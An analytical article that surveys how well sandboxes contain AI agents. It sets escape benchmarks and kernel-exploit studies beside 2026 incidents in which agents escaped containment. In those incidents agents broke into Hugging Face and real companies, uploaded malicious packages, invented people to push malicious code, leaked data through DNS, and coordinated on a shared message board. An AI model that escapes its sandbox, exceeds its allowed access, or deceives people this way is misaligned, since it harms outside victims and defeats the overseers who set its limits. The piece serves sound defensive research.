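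| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 14% | 33% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 49% | 52% | 66% | 68% | 64% | 84% |

Smaller and open-weight models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 in 16%, and GPT-5-nano in 10%. None of the four solved anything above level 2.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which announced the first results, said that no model had solved the hardest tasks. This was no longer true within about two months. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks. The benchmark is now too easy to measure further progress, at least in its public form, but AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own use.

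The percentages for single tasks are imprecise because each comes from about five attempts. A model that escaped all five times could have a true success rate as low as 57%, and one that never escaped could have a rate as high as 43%. The paper also gives Opus 4.5's overall success rate as 49%, 52% or 56% in different places, and its text reports no escapes at level 5, although its detailed results include two. Neither the small samples nor these inconsistencies change the overall conclusion.

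The experts' difficulty ratings are a poor predictor of the models' results at the top of the scale. Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4, where both tasks involve Kubernetes. The level 5 tasks include two well-documented kernel flaws with published exploits, so a model may have learned more about them in training. Researchers who assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models could therefore misjudge which weaknesses are urgent.

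### Tokens, hints and crashes

In the first round, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the average success rate across tasks by about the same number of percentage points. A model's failure at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that it would fail at a larger one. Many attempts cost only about a dollar each, so an attacker could afford to make a lot of them.

How a model uses its tokens also matters. On one task, nearly all the successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the model needs to do a minimum amount of work and that longer attempts help. On another, some successful attempts were very short and others very long, so several short attempts may work better there than a single long one.

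The team gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that named the weakness, to separate the difficulty of finding it from the difficulty of exploiting it. With budgets below about 100,000 tokens, hints helped both models a lot, which means that much of the difficulty at that stage was in finding the weakness. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The team suspects that GPT-5 learned useful things about its environment when it had to explore without a hint.

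The larger budgets in the second round make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models. They also exposed a new problem in which models sometimes crashed their own sandbox while trying to exploit it. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in about half to two-thirds of the other new models' failures. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure, which is reasonable because a crash on a real system would attract attention and stop the agent. But the 84% probably understates how often Mythos Preview would get out if it could restart a crashed sandbox and try again.

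Some of the low scores came from models that stopped early. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, a far lower rate than the older GPT-5's, and it stopped before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures. In nearly half of its attempts it wrote something that looked like a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5 continued until it reached the token limit. A low score from a model that stops early is poor evidence that a container would hold it, because a different prompt might get it to continue.

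### Misconfigured containers don't hold

The difficulty levels mix two kinds of weakness. Eight of the tasks have a bad setting or an excessive privilege, and the other ten use a software flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. In totals calculated from the paper's task-by-task results, the six models in the table escaped in 90 to 100% of attempts on the first kind. On the software flaws, GPT-5 escaped in 10% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 13%, three other models in 38 to 44%, and Mythos Preview in 74%.

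All six of these models escaped from containers with an exposed Docker socket or full privileges, and the older ones needed only a modest budget to do so. Such settings are already dangerous with current models.

A separate test, Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, gave similar results. It has 15 challenges: eight require the model to escape from a Docker container, three to send data past network filters and four to find planted secrets. To pass an escape challenge, the model must write a particular file on the host, which a second container then checks. Seven of the escape challenges have a planted misconfiguration. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, each solved the same five of these seven. One of the two failures occurred because the container lacked files that the model needed to build its program.

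The challenges in SandboxBench were easier because the models had hints about which techniques to use. Inspect Evals has published no results for the version without hints.

Researchers can also overlook a weakness they didn't plant. The team developing SandboxEscapeBench found four unintended ways out. In two, models logged in to the virtual machine over the network with default credentials, one of which a model remembered from public code. In the other two, the kernel had a second flaw that was easier to exploit than the planted one. The team closed all four. Its members were security specialists building a test of escapes, so an ordinary evaluation team should expect to miss weaknesses too.

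### There is no rate for a patched container

The 84% does not estimate Mythos Preview's chance of escaping from a well-configured container, because every task in SandboxEscapeBench has a deliberate weakness with a known exploit. The five kernel flaws date from 2016 to 2022, and a host with current updates would have none of them. In at least one kernel task, the container also ran without the system call filter and had the broad administrative capability that Docker normally withholds.

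SandboxBench comes closest to testing an ordinary container. Its eighth escape challenge uses Docker's default configuration with no planted flaw, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape. The result covers only one older model, so it provides almost no evidence about current ones.

The paper nevertheless recommends treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. It cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. The benchmark supports part of this advice by showing that a container is unsafe when someone has made a common mistake or fallen behind on updates. For a patched container without such mistakes, the recommendation depends on whether models can exploit kernel flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

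### How well models exploit the kernel

Several tests measure how well models exploit the Linux kernel, though most use flaws that are already public. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the kernel. Each of the 193 kernel tasks runs in a virtual machine, where the model's program has few privileges and a restricted view of the system, much as it would in a container. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to take control of the kernel and read a secret stored outside the restricted area.

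GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 of ExploitGym's kernel flaws (11%) and Mythos Preview on 12 (6%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded on one each. Success rates were much higher on SandboxEscapeBench, where Mythos Preview exploited the kernel flaws in 21 of 25 attempts. Those flaws were famous and had published exploits, while ExploitGym's kernel set includes bugs that were found by automated testing and may be very hard to exploit.

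ExploitGym's scores understate the risk of a breakout because it counts a success only if the model used the intended flaw, although an escape by any route defeats the sandbox. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, reported that Mythos Preview had 157 such successes across the whole benchmark but obtained the secret 226 times. The scores also overstate the risk because these runs had standard defences switched off, including limits on user namespaces, and an ordinary container can't create user namespaces anyway. Wang and colleagues found that the defences reduced success substantially but didn't eliminate it.

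Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested the steps that come before a complete exploit, such as reading protected kernel memory or changing a chosen part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of 25 Linux tasks when it had a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It completed 23 when it had an example program that demonstrated the flaw.

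Repeated attempts also made a large difference. In five further runs with the example program, GPT-5.4 completed an average of 41% of the Linux tasks per run, but 21 of the 25 at least once. Although the study appeared in September 2026, its strongest model predates Mythos Preview, so current models would probably score higher.

These results make it more important to install updates promptly. A published patch reveals where the flaw was, and *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found that agents could reproduce more than half of 100 exploitable kernel flaws at a practical cost. Reproducing a flaw is easier than escaping through it, but it is the first step. A host updated a month late may be exposed for that month to any model that can read the patch.

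Models can also look for unreported flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its own model to search for them. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the model found several Linux flaws that let a user with no special permissions take complete control of the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws into a working exploit.

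Some of these exploits may not work from inside a container, because Docker's filter blocks system calls that an ordinary user can make. Still, they are the best evidence against relying on a shared kernel alone, because they show that at least one model can find new kernel flaws and turn them into working attacks. SandboxEscapeBench didn't test that ability. Anthropic reported these findings about a model it sells, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

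Models also appear to need help with the hardest cases. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked with human experts on an exploit for a hardened Linux kernel. The model tried known techniques that could not work on that kernel, and realized this only after they failed. Once an expert explained how the kernel had arranged its memory, the model chose a suitable technique, and the team won a public contest with the resulting exploit. The paper concludes that complex flaws still require human expertise at critical steps. That may be true of Opus 4.6 but may not hold for stronger models, since Mythos Preview had 12 successes on ExploitGym's kernel tasks and Opus 4.6 had only one.

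Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out the sceptics' argument that Anthropic exaggerated its model's lead, partly because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. That match is a concern for anyone choosing a sandbox, because it means more than one company has a model with such abilities. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI describes it as a modest improvement on these benchmarks. No SandboxEscapeBench scores seem to be public for Mythos 5 or any later model, so the Mythos Preview figures are best read as a minimum for the strongest models now in use.

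A fully patched, carefully configured container will probably stop most models most of the time, but nobody has measured how often it would stop the best ones. A shared kernel shouldn't be the only boundary in a test where a strong model is told to attack its surroundings. A container alone is easier to justify for routine work on a dedicated host with nothing valuable on it.

### The Mythos Preview escape test

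Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Mythos Preview, describes a test of an earlier internal version of the model in a sandbox with no planted exercise to solve. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and find a way to send a message to the researcher in charge. The computer could reach only a few chosen services. The model developed a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and sent the message.

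The model then published details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic said the model did not access its own weights, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*.

This test is more realistic than a benchmark task in one way, because Anthropic had set up the restrictions to keep the model in. But it is a single success, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. The model got out by defeating the restrictions on its network access, which it could have done without touching the host's kernel, so the test adds little to the dispute over shared kernels. It does show that a model this capable can find a way through a restricted network when asked to.

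### No escape rates for gVisor or microVMs

None of these tests measures how often a model escapes from gVisor or a microVM. SandboxEscapeBench explicitly excludes attacks on the hypervisor, and SandboxBench offers only Docker and Kubernetes sandboxes. ExploitGym and the kernel study by Jang and colleagues run their targets in virtual machines, but a model succeeds by attacking the kernel inside the virtual machine and doesn't have to reach the host. The case for the stronger sandboxes therefore still rests on their design, which doesn't show how much longer they would contain a capable model.

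Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor in commercial use that let a guest corrupt memory on the host, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that the monitor was written in a memory-safe language and that the model could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, though an attacker might have used it to cause a crash. This is encouraging for virtual machines, because the same model produced many working exploits for the kernel. But it is only one flaw, and a later model might succeed where this one failed in April 2026.

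Researchers could start to fill this gap with existing tools. SandboxBench accepts a user's own Docker configuration, and gVisor works as a Docker runtime, so a team could probably run the escape challenges against gVisor with few changes. The check for a file on the real host would also follow METR's advice on scoring escapes from gVisor. Inspect Evals warns that a "contained" result can mean either that the sandbox blocked the attack or that the agent never made a proper attempt, so the team would have to read the transcripts to tell which.

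## Do sandboxes fail at the kernel or at the network and its settings?

Without escape rates for the stronger sandboxes, researchers have to rely partly on past failures to decide where to put their effort. Some, like Narasimha and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, favour a stronger boundary around the kernel. On this view, the network's safety depends on the kernel's, because an attacker who controls the host's kernel can also switch off any network rules the host enforces.

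Others worry more about permitted services, open networks and credentials. An agent seeking the answers to a test needs a connection to wherever they are stored, and it has little need to attack the kernel if an ordinary connection will do. In a small example from Red Hat's test, a virtual machine let data out through a standard download tool.

The incidents of 2026 are useful evidence here because, unlike in the escape benchmarks, nobody planted the weaknesses.

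### A broken exercise in 2024

The best-known early case is in OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model. The model had to break into a program in another container to get a secret, but a fault in the test infrastructure had kept that container from starting. While looking for it on the network, the model found that it could send commands to the host's Docker daemon, which had been left exposed by mistake. It used the daemon to get the secret without solving the exercise.

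The episode involved one exercise, and the model never left the virtual machine that hosted the test. The cause was a misconfiguration, not a flaw in the kernel or Docker. An exposed Docker socket is the same kind of misconfiguration, and current models exploit it almost every time in AISI's benchmark.

### The package store at OpenAI

The largest incident began with a service that OpenAI had deliberately made available. OpenAI's agents worked in containers with no direct internet access, but many tasks require extra software. OpenAI therefore let the containers contact Artifactory, a JFrog program that keeps copies of public software packages and fetches new ones on request. Because Artifactory could reach the internet, the agents had an indirect connection to it.

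Agents first got out this way on 26 May 2026, through a flaw that let them make the store send requests on their behalf. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around the same time. On 26 June, agents taking the exploit benchmark ExploitGym used a second, previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the store. All the sandboxes shared one ordinary credential for the store, and the flaw let the agents exchange it for a more powerful one.

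A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation, saw that agents were using the store to pass messages and reach other systems, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI then took it offline, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flawed functions and built a replacement.

The evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again through another unknown flaw in the rebuilt store. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke in using flaws in its systems and access keys that its users had accidentally published. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found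 about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's investigation started with an alert on 19 July about unusual use of the store's accounts. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its incident, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

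OpenAI's rule against direct internet access held throughout, but the agents got around it through software that was allowed that access. This part of the incident therefore supports the view that sandboxes fail at the network. However, the network settings were mostly as OpenAI intended, and the way out depended on flaws that JFrog didn't know about. Someone reviewing only the settings would probably have approved the store.

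### Root on the host and an unpatched kernel

OpenAI's agents also broke out of their sandboxes into the host. On 9 July, one of them gained root access to the virtual machine that its sandbox ran on, and a second agent independently did the same later that night. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of weakness the agents used.

After gaining root access to the virtual machine, the second agent tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it because they didn't depend on that machine. It then went through the package store, as other agents had already done without leaving their sandboxes. This suggests that the kernel boundary wasn't the most important barrier.

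A kernel flaw did more damage on 19 July. Agents found that the Linux kernel on a machine running the package store had a recently published vulnerability. They adapted a public exploit for it, escaped the store's container and gained root access to the machine. OpenAI reports that they could then move through the connected systems. Agents also gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster that day.

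Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, blames OpenAI for rebuilding the store without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who was not involved in the investigation. His criticism seems fair, since a routine update would have fixed the flaw and OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over the earlier store.

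Two details limit how much this stage supports the kernel side. OpenAI says this exploit played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. The timeline shows that agents had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets more than an hour before they became root on that machine. The agents therefore did some of the worst damage that day with credentials, without help from this exploit.

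The container that failed on 19 July held the package store. Moving the agents into gVisor or microVMs would have left the store's container as weak as before. Escape benchmarks miss this kind of problem because they test only the sandbox the model starts in. In a real cluster, the services next to the sandbox often run in ordinary containers too, and an agent that takes one over starts its next attack from there.

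All the public evidence for the kernel stage comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's repairs address both the kernel and the network. It required microVMs for every workload in this research environment, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and eventually removed Artifactory. The new design has independent sets of network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact.

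### Networks left open by mistake

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reports three incidents, spread over six runs, and in each incident Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

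All of them happened in exercises supplied by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. Claude had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this. But the network was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The three incidents went as follows:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.
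- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI removed it, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

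Claude did this with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, against whatever it could reach over the open network. It didn't need to defeat any part of a sandbox. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the attacks.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other case as serious. The open network had gone unnoticed for about six months, even though Anthropic was storing the transcripts that showed it.

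Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to the danger of an open network. It includes only the runs in which Claude broke into a real system, not those in which it used the internet harmlessly. Some runs also gave Claude more reason than others to look outside. The risk is presumably much higher when an exercise tells a model to attack a target it can't reach.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because the victims could be reached only over the internet. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it now says that the models were reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

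The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* locates the problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four. The Next Web had previously reported three breaches at three labs that used the same vendor. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular, which it described as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Green also mentions a case at Google in which the Gemini model attacked some websites.

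A shared supplier can pass the same mistake to several labs, and each lab may assume that someone else has checked the network. According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular responded that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments and plans to publish a white paper.

### AISI's tests with the internet switched on

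In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents ran in virtual machines, and AISI had deliberately given them full internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what agents did with that access between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One recipient suspected an attack and opened the code in their own sandbox.

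Reported totals for the incident differ because they measure different things. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted outside the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long line of activity rather than separate incidents.

Only some of the 19 actions were against real people, according to the longer technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). AISI's summary can also be misread as saying that every action was aimed at a real person or organisation. The safest short description is 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

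Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates can't be applied to other tests because they come from two particular exercises, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the activity had lasted three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live, and is now adding some.

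This incident is the clearest evidence against relying on a kernel boundary alone. AISI found no attempt to break out of the virtual machines or attack its own systems. The virtual machines worked as intended, and the agents still attacked strangers. The machines also didn't fully separate the agents from one another. One agent left offers of collaboration and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

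AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It is building similar controls into its cyber ranges, and will now require teams to justify internet access.

### Name lookups in September

DNS servers often forward a lookup to other servers, including one run by the domain's owner. A sandbox that blocks web traffic but allows DNS lookups therefore leaves a narrow channel for sending out data hidden in the names being looked up.

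According to Green, one of OpenAI's agents used DNS to communicate with a chatbot outside the company, and OpenAI then paused further training runs of its latest internal model. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dates the event to 20 September and says the agent got past a filter on DNS traffic. OpenAI stopped the affected run.

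Only one agent in one training run is known to have been involved. But OpenAI had spent the previous two months tightening its networks, so its staff were presumably looking for this sort of gap. The case suggests that blocking the internet takes more than a single setting. Every service a sandbox needs, even one as basic as name lookup, has to be closed or controlled separately.

### What OpenClaw learned about AISI

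Information can also leak into a sandbox from the organisation that runs it. In AISI's OpenClaw study, published in April 2026, researchers tested this by asking the sandboxed agent to find out as much as it could about where it was and why. At first they blocked all external network access except calls to language models through internal proxies.

OpenClaw identified AISI, one of its employees and its past research. It also worked out the cloud provider and the type of hardware from identifiers and version numbers visible inside the sandbox. According to AISI, the agent's own configuration files showed how the institute routes and authenticates calls to models.

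After each round, the researchers removed or hid what the agent had used, but it repeatedly found the same facts another way. The proxy it bypassed was one of these attempted fixes.

The agent was told to investigate, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would do so unprompted. The agent got the facts without attacking anything, from settings, certificates and one service that revealed more than it needed to, so this was a failure of configuration. A stronger kernel boundary would have hidden some hardware details but left the rest exposed.

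AISI gives two reasons to care about facts that seem harmless by themselves. An agent that knows how its network is arranged has a better idea of where to attack. One that knows it is in an AISI test may behave differently, for example by deliberately performing badly. Many evaluations also let agents use outside websites, and an agent could send them what it has learned in its requests.

### Which barrier would have stopped each incident

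The table below compares five barriers. Its entries are all inferred from the published accounts, because nobody has rerun these incidents in other sandboxes. "No network" means the agent's sandbox can't make any connections, including name lookups. "Checked allowlist" means a proxy outside the sandbox allows connections only to named hosts, and someone has tested it before the run.

| Incident | Plain container | gVisor | MicroVM | No network | Checked allowlist |
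|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 exercise, 2024: exposed Docker daemon | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, May to July 2026: way out through the package store | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the store itself had no open route to the internet |
| OpenAI, 9 July: root on the sandbox's virtual machine | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 19 July: kernel flaw beneath the package store | No | Probably, if the store ran in it | Probably, if the store ran in it | Yes | No, because the store was a permitted service |
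| Anthropic and Irregular, 2026: network open by mistake | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AISI, July 2026: network open on purpose | No | No | No | Yes | Mostly, if permitted sites were read-only |
| OpenAI, September 2026: data in name lookups | No | No | No | Yes | Only if it also covered name lookups |
| AISI's OpenClaw study, 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The exposed Docker daemon accepted commands over the network, so a program in gVisor or a microVM could have sent them too. On 19 July, running the store in a microVM would probably have confined the kernel exploit to that virtual machine, but agents in control of the store could still have used any of its credentials and connections.

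In AISI's July runs, a list of permitted sites would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that the agent used to contact people. GitHub is harder to block because an agent may have a good reason to download tools from it. A rule like Hawk's, which lets agents copy code from GitHub but not send changes back, would have stopped the malicious contribution.

A stronger kernel boundary around the agent's own sandbox would not have prevented any of the incidents whose cause is known. Cutting off the network would have prevented nearly all of them, but it would also have prevented much of the work. The o1 exercise needed a target to attack, AISI's agents needed tools, and OpenAI's agents needed packages. OpenClaw couldn't have run without a connection to a language model.

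Researchers will usually have to choose an allowlist, and its column has the most conditions. An allowlist works well against a network left open by accident, but badly when a permitted service itself provides the way out, because the proxy then approves the traffic it should stop. A team can reduce this risk by checking where each permitted service can connect, and by filling a package store in advance so that the store needs no internet access during the run.

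### Why the kernel may matter more than the incidents suggest

Kernel failures are probably more common than they appear in the public record. An attack on another company has a victim who may notice and complain, whereas an escape that stays on the host may leave only a few log entries that nobody reads. OpenAI's agents had root on the virtual machine beneath their sandbox on 9 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came ten days later and was about something else.

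Agents also tend to take the easiest route. On 9 July, the agent tried the package store after OpenAI's network controls refused a connection. When a kernel exploit became useful on 19 July, other agents found one, adapted it and used it. If researchers close the easy routes through the network, they should expect more attempts on the kernel. Models already exploit known kernel flaws in most attempts on AISI's benchmark. Those on the kernel side can therefore accept everything in the table and still argue that the kernel barrier will matter more in a year.

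The incidents are also a narrow sample. Most come from cybersecurity tests, in which the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Several involved tasks that were impossible or seemed so. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A model fixing bugs in an ordinary repository is under less pressure to look for a workaround, and its sandbox may fail through accidents that never make the news.

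These are good reasons to keep a strong kernel boundary, but the evidence so far favors fixing the network and its settings first. Open networks, permitted services and exposed credentials account for all the known harm to outsiders. Bad settings also take little or no skill to exploit. The attacks in Anthropic's tests needed only weak passwords and similar openings, while exploiting a kernel usually takes a capable model and an unpatched machine.

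Researchers can test for this kind of failure before a run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, through every kind of connection it supports, and confirming that each attempt fails. Anthropic says that careful validation of all internet access paths would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. AISI has gone further and used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. It published a case study of this work in July 2026, three weeks before its agents' activity came to light. The exercise couldn't have prevented that incident, because the network had been left open deliberately.

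## Can isolation be relied on without knowing how the model will behave?

People who would strengthen the kernel boundary and people who would fix the network first mostly agree that a well-built sandbox should contain a program no matter what it tries. Ordinary computer security treats untrusted code this way. If this approach also works for AI agents, researchers can test a model safely without knowing anything about its aims. Otherwise, they also need evidence about how the model behaves and someone to watch the run.

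### The case that sound engineering is enough

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, Rob Whiteley, head of the development environment company Coder, argues that the OpenAI incident mainly shows how badly people build sandboxes. He accepts that the best models are good at hacking, but says many sandboxes lack the access controls and separated privileges common on company networks, so they are easy to escape. He thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome.

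Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tested advanced models' hacking abilities, similarly says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such a breakout could happen and didn't take the basic measures to prevent it. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, most cybersecurity practitioners see the incidents this way.

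*The Sandboxing Manifesto*, from Reliability Engineering, argues that nobody should trust an agent, even if models usually behave well, because its behaviour depends on whatever text it has just read. With a sandbox, researchers have to trust only a specification, a written description of what the agent can reach. They can check it by trying a forbidden connection and seeing it fail, but no comparable check shows how a model will act next time. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who has long called for stronger sandboxes, says in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the models are very difficult to understand.

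Whiteley wants a measurable definition of a good sandbox. He recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a draft standard from March 2026, which divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network, credentials and logging. Each layer gets a strength score:

| Score | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A convention that the sandboxed program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside, but an operator could reconfigure |
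| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once the limit is set |
| 4 | The structure of the sandbox, because the protected resource isn't there at all |

A sandbox needs at least a 2 for each of files, network and credentials to count as protected against data theft. Whiteley estimates that OpenAI's environment had a 2 for network and a 0 or 1 for credentials. The network layer would have met the minimum, even though the agents got out through it by exploiting an unknown flaw in the package store. A team that built its network to this minimum could have had the same weakness. A sandbox with no network device would score a 4 for network and would have blocked that route.

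Whiteley admits that nearly all the taxonomy's product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. He also admits that it doesn't cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly a warning reaches a person, so he calls for automatic kill switches in labs' infrastructure. This concedes a lot to the other side, because a kill switch is useful only if someone or something is watching the agent.

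### Flaws that the builders don't know about

The main objection to relying on engineering is that a capable model may find flaws the sandbox's builders missed. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". A specification has the same weakness because it covers only the routes its author considered.

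Stronger software doesn't fully answer this objection. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by security firm Trail of Bits on OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model succeeded so often that the report's author concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gave the model more code to attack. These findings weaken the reassurance from April 2026, when Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

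The result may well be a reason to build better virtual machines, such as microVMs, which have far fewer devices. But nobody can show that a better virtual machine has no flaws left.

The AI as Normal Technology essay agrees with the engineers that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but says that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. It favours spending on control (safeguards outside the model) over more spending on alignment (changes to the model itself). It also admits having been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That admission matters to anyone relying on engineering alone, because the lab has to get the engineering right for every run.

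### Green's argument about worms

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. One argument in the essay starts from the fact that OpenAI's agents changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in the shared package store.

Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which make each hijacked model spread the same text. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that these are the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. If email or shared documents replaced the package store, a worm could spread among people's personal agents. Green says nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a test.

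The attack can spread without breaking any sandbox, because each agent reads text it is allowed to read. Whether the attack spreads depends on how the model responds. A research team can stop it by giving every sandbox its own copy of each service. The owner of a personal agent usually can't, because reading other people's messages is part of the agent's job. Green's warning is therefore more serious for agents in everyday use than for well-separated experiments.

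### The containment argument of 2016

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might break out, meaning by AGI a system about as capable as a person or more so. Researchers learn about such a system's abilities and motives mainly by testing it. But if it can find new security flaws, the test itself may be dangerous, and the researchers won't know this until they have run it.

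One example is an AGI trained only to get a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in a Mario game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number the game can store. An AGI might do the same, then find that the software around the game can hold a larger number, and break into that too. Each escape raises its score, so it has a reason to continue even though it has no hostile aim. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly when they broke into Hugging Face to do better on a benchmark.

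Babcock and colleagues listed goals that many kinds of AGI would probably develop during testing. The incidents of 2026 match some of them:

| Predicted goal | Do current systems behave this way? |
|---|---|
| Pass the test, even without the ability it measures | Yes. OpenAI's agents looked for answers instead of solving the tasks. |
| Take control of the test environment | Sometimes. The agents took over the package store and read cloud secrets. |
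| Find security flaws that help with the other goals | Yes. The agents used previously unknown flaws. |
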